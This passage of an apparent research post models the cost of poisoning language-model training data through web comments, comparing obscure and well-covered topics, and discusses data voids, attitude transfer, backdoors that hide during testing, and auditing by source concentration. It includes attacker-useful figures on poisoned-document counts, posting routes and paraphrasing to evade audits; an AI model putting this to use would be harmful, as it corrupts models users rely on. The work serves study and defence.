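For the well-covered subject, the $70 million figure is misleading because there aren't enough pages to comment on, whatever the budget. Seven billion attempts is more than three times the number of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. About 4% of posted comments reach the corpus, so the attacker would have to post about 230 million, but the archive has only about 73 million pages with comments. Posting several comments on one page doesn't help, because the page still counts as only one document.

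The obscure subject requires only 44% more poisoned documents than the invented phrase. A subject with m = L(1 − s)/s clean documents or fewer requires no more than the phrase does. That threshold is about 28 clean documents for an attacker who wants a 90% share of the topic, and 250 for one who wants half.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows the number of attempts.

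| Assumption | Invented phrase | 40 clean documents | 1,000,000 clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 190,000 | 277,000 | 7 billion |
| Learning threshold of 2,500 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 7 billion |
| Target share of 50% | 190,000 | 190,000 | 770 million |
| Target share of 99% | 190,000 | 3 million | 76 billion |
| Attacker already has a list of pages with comments (inclusion about 4%) | 6,300 | 9,100 | 230 million |
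| Attacker posts only where no account is needed (inclusion 0.03%) | 840,000 | 1.2 million | 30 billion |

The learning threshold matters most for obscure subjects and has no effect on the well-covered one. It is also the least certain number in the model, because the figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor experiment, which used poisoned documents much longer than a typical comment.

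The threshold may also depend on how the developer trains the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that taught models to answer "Michael" in German, but not control prompts. With 100,000 clean examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

That minimum applies to batches of 128 examples, and a fixed count doesn't fully describe the results. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the best success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even as the researchers added up to 400,000 clean examples. So dilution can weaken an attack near the threshold but has little effect well above it. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings would have to plant more than the minimum.

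The two requirements might also add together. If a model needs 250 documents to learn a claim even after the attacker has offset the competing text, the attacker would need 610 documents and about 470,000 attempts for a topic with 40 clean documents. No experiment has tested this.

### Influence without a majority

A 90% share of a topic is hard to reach, but an attacker may only want a model to mention a claim occasionally or lean slightly towards a product. A small share may be enough for that, and the first few percentage points take by far the fewest documents to gain.

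If a topic has m clean documents, an attacker needs to plant m/9 documents to raise their share of it from 0 to 10%. Raising the share from 80% to 90% takes another 9m − 4m = 5m documents, or 45 times as many. For the subject with a million clean documents, a 1% share would take about 10,000 planted documents and 7.8 million attempts. That is still a large campaign, but a 90% share would take about 900 times as many attempts.

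The cost model suggests that an attacker would find it very hard to control most of what a language model learns about a well-covered subject. Such subjects may still be vulnerable, because in the vaccine experiment a topic share that was probably below 10% seems to have had some effect.

### Few people ask about obscure subjects

One objection to worrying about data voids is that planting a false claim about something nobody asks about does little harm. The model can be extended to test this. Suppose that users ask V questions about a topic while the model is in use, and that the model repeats the planted claim in a fraction s of its answers. Above the learning threshold, the number of planted documents per affected answer is

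k / (s·V) = m / [(1 − s)·V]

The size of a topic matters only relative to the number of questions people ask about it. If a subject with a million documents attracts 25,000 times as many questions as one with 40, an attacker has to write the same number of documents per affected answer for both. Below the threshold, an obscure subject takes even more documents per affected answer, because the attacker needs 250 documents however few people ask. The objection is therefore right about most obscure subjects.

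Some subjects draw many questions even though little has been written about them. A newly approved drug for a rare disease may have few independent pages about it, while every patient who receives it has reason to ask about it. A small software package may have little documentation but run on thousands of computers. The harm from each wrong answer also varies. A false dose can injure someone, and a single answer may be enough for an attacker who wants to deceive one particular person.

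An attacker can also get the trigger into the prompt without anyone typing it. Zhang and colleagues describe a publisher that puts a gibberish trigger on its own web pages so that a chatbot that looks them up can't produce a useful answer from them. The attacker doesn't need to do this with the file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, since the victim could type such a path in their daily work.

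### Data voids can fill

A second objection is that a void closes once people notice it. This does happen in search. Suppose an attacker wrote 360 of the 400 documents on a topic, and the press then publishes 400 reports exposing the false claim. The attacker's share falls from 90% to 45%. To get back to 90%, the attacker would need 3,600 more documents.

But corrections reach only models that developers train later, and someone has to notice the false claim first. A false statement about a minor medicine could go unnoticed for years. Attackers who need publicity are therefore more likely to have their claims corrected than those who can wait for the right person to ask.

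### Broad changes and difficult behaviours

In this model, only text on the topic competes with the planted documents. That assumption is poor for an attacker who wants to change a language model's behaviour on every subject.

Halder and colleagues give a mathematical reason why general damage should fade quickly as the poisoned fraction shrinks. Suppose training has settled at the lowest point of a smooth error curve, and a fraction ε of poisoned data shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The curve is flat at its lowest point, so the error rises with the square of the shift, and cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

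Their trained models did not follow this rule exactly, because the measured exponent was not a whole number. The researchers suggest that the difference could arise if rare examples carry much of the information in the data. In either case, corpus share is the right measure for this kind of attack.

A general attitude may work the same way. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from another model that was instructed to love a target such as the United Kingdom. The new models picked up the attitude even though the researchers had filtered out mentions of the target. With the poisoned share held at 40%, training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was just as effective as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

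A reader of the post suggested that ordinary text may work against an attitude that affects many subjects, but not against a rare trigger. This fits the distinction between topic and corpus, though comparing only two fine-tuning mixtures gives limited evidence. The effect could also have reached its maximum with the smaller dataset.

Behaviours that are harder to train may need more poison, even when the topic is narrow. Draganov and colleagues propose describing an attack by its "mass", which is how far the poisoned dataset departs from a normal one, and its "sophistication", which is how hard the attack's goal is to train into a model. They ask whether more sophisticated attacks need more mass. They would like to understand, for example, attacks meant to produce a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during testing, and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successor.

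Neither quantity has a unit yet, so nobody can use them to predict L. Another reader objected that sophistication also depends on the model, since no amount of poison can teach a model to scheme if it isn't capable of scheming. Hu and colleagues' results support this objection, because the same poison worked better in larger models. An attacker might be able to reach a threshold in a more capable model that is out of reach in a small one.

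### Auditing sources by topic

Developers who look only for large contributors would miss most attacks on small topics. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a threshold of 0.001% would flag a source only when it reached 100,000 documents. The attacker on an obscure subject needs far fewer, at 360. An attacker could supply 90% of the documents on each of 277 such subjects before reaching the threshold.

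*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of this kind of concentration. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset that draws on Common Crawl. They looked for documents that shared long sequences of words with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

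They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The highest rate was almost 15 times the overall rate, so the overall rate greatly understated how much of the political text came from the state.

Counting websites would not have revealed this either, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other sites, where they could look like independent sources.

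Waight and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. The training was concentrated on this material, so the result doesn't show what 6,400 articles would do in a full corpus. The researchers point out that state media can influence models without anyone intending to poison them.

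A developer could apply the same approach to other topics by grouping documents that mention a name or phrase, linking pages that share wording, and measuring how concentrated the sources are. One possible measure is the effective number of sources,

N = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

where each q is one source's share of the documents on the topic. If 400 people wrote one document each, N is 400. If one attacker wrote 360 and 40 other people wrote one each, N is about 1.2. But if the attacker used 360 websites and the audit treated each as a separate source, N would be 400 again. Linking copied wording is therefore essential, and an attacker who paraphrases every document could still avoid detection.

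Larger reference collections would help identify known sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles, which researchers could use to repeat the Chinese comparison for many other countries. Such collections would not help identify an unknown attacker whose text appears in none of them.

Much of the research called "training data auditing" has a different purpose. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests whether a model trained on particular books, papers or medical records. Such a test could help outsiders check whether a suspicious page reached a model whose corpus is secret, but it doesn't show how many independent sources the model had on the same subject.

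Comparing sources seems promising, but it is hardest where there are few of them, and in a data void there may be no second dataset to compare. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents checked scientific datasets for signs of poisoning. Consistency with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high risk rating, well ahead of statistical anomalies. The ratings were the agents' own, so this shows what influenced their judgement rather than how often they were right.

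Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar defence for web data, in which an item is trusted only if it appears on many different websites. Applied to text, this would force an attacker to use more sites, but it would also discard true facts that only one or two sites report. A model trained on the remaining text would have even less information about obscure subjects.

An audit for topics dominated by one source would flag many harmless ones, such as a village that only one local historian has written about online. Developers could start with subjects where a false answer would do the most damage, such as medicines and software packages, and add text from sources they have checked. If an attacker has 360 documents on a topic with 40 clean ones, adding 320 more clean documents would reduce the attacker's share from 90% to 50%.

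Some attacks would pass even a thorough topic audit. *Winter Soldier* (2025) shows that a model can learn a secret sequence from poisoned text that makes up less than 0.005% of its training data. The sequence itself appears nowhere in the corpus, so searching for it would find nothing. To filter out the poison in their own experiments, Draganov and colleagues told a model exactly what the attack was and which target to look for, and had it check every example three times. After they removed everything it flagged, models trained on the remaining examples still picked up the planted attitude.
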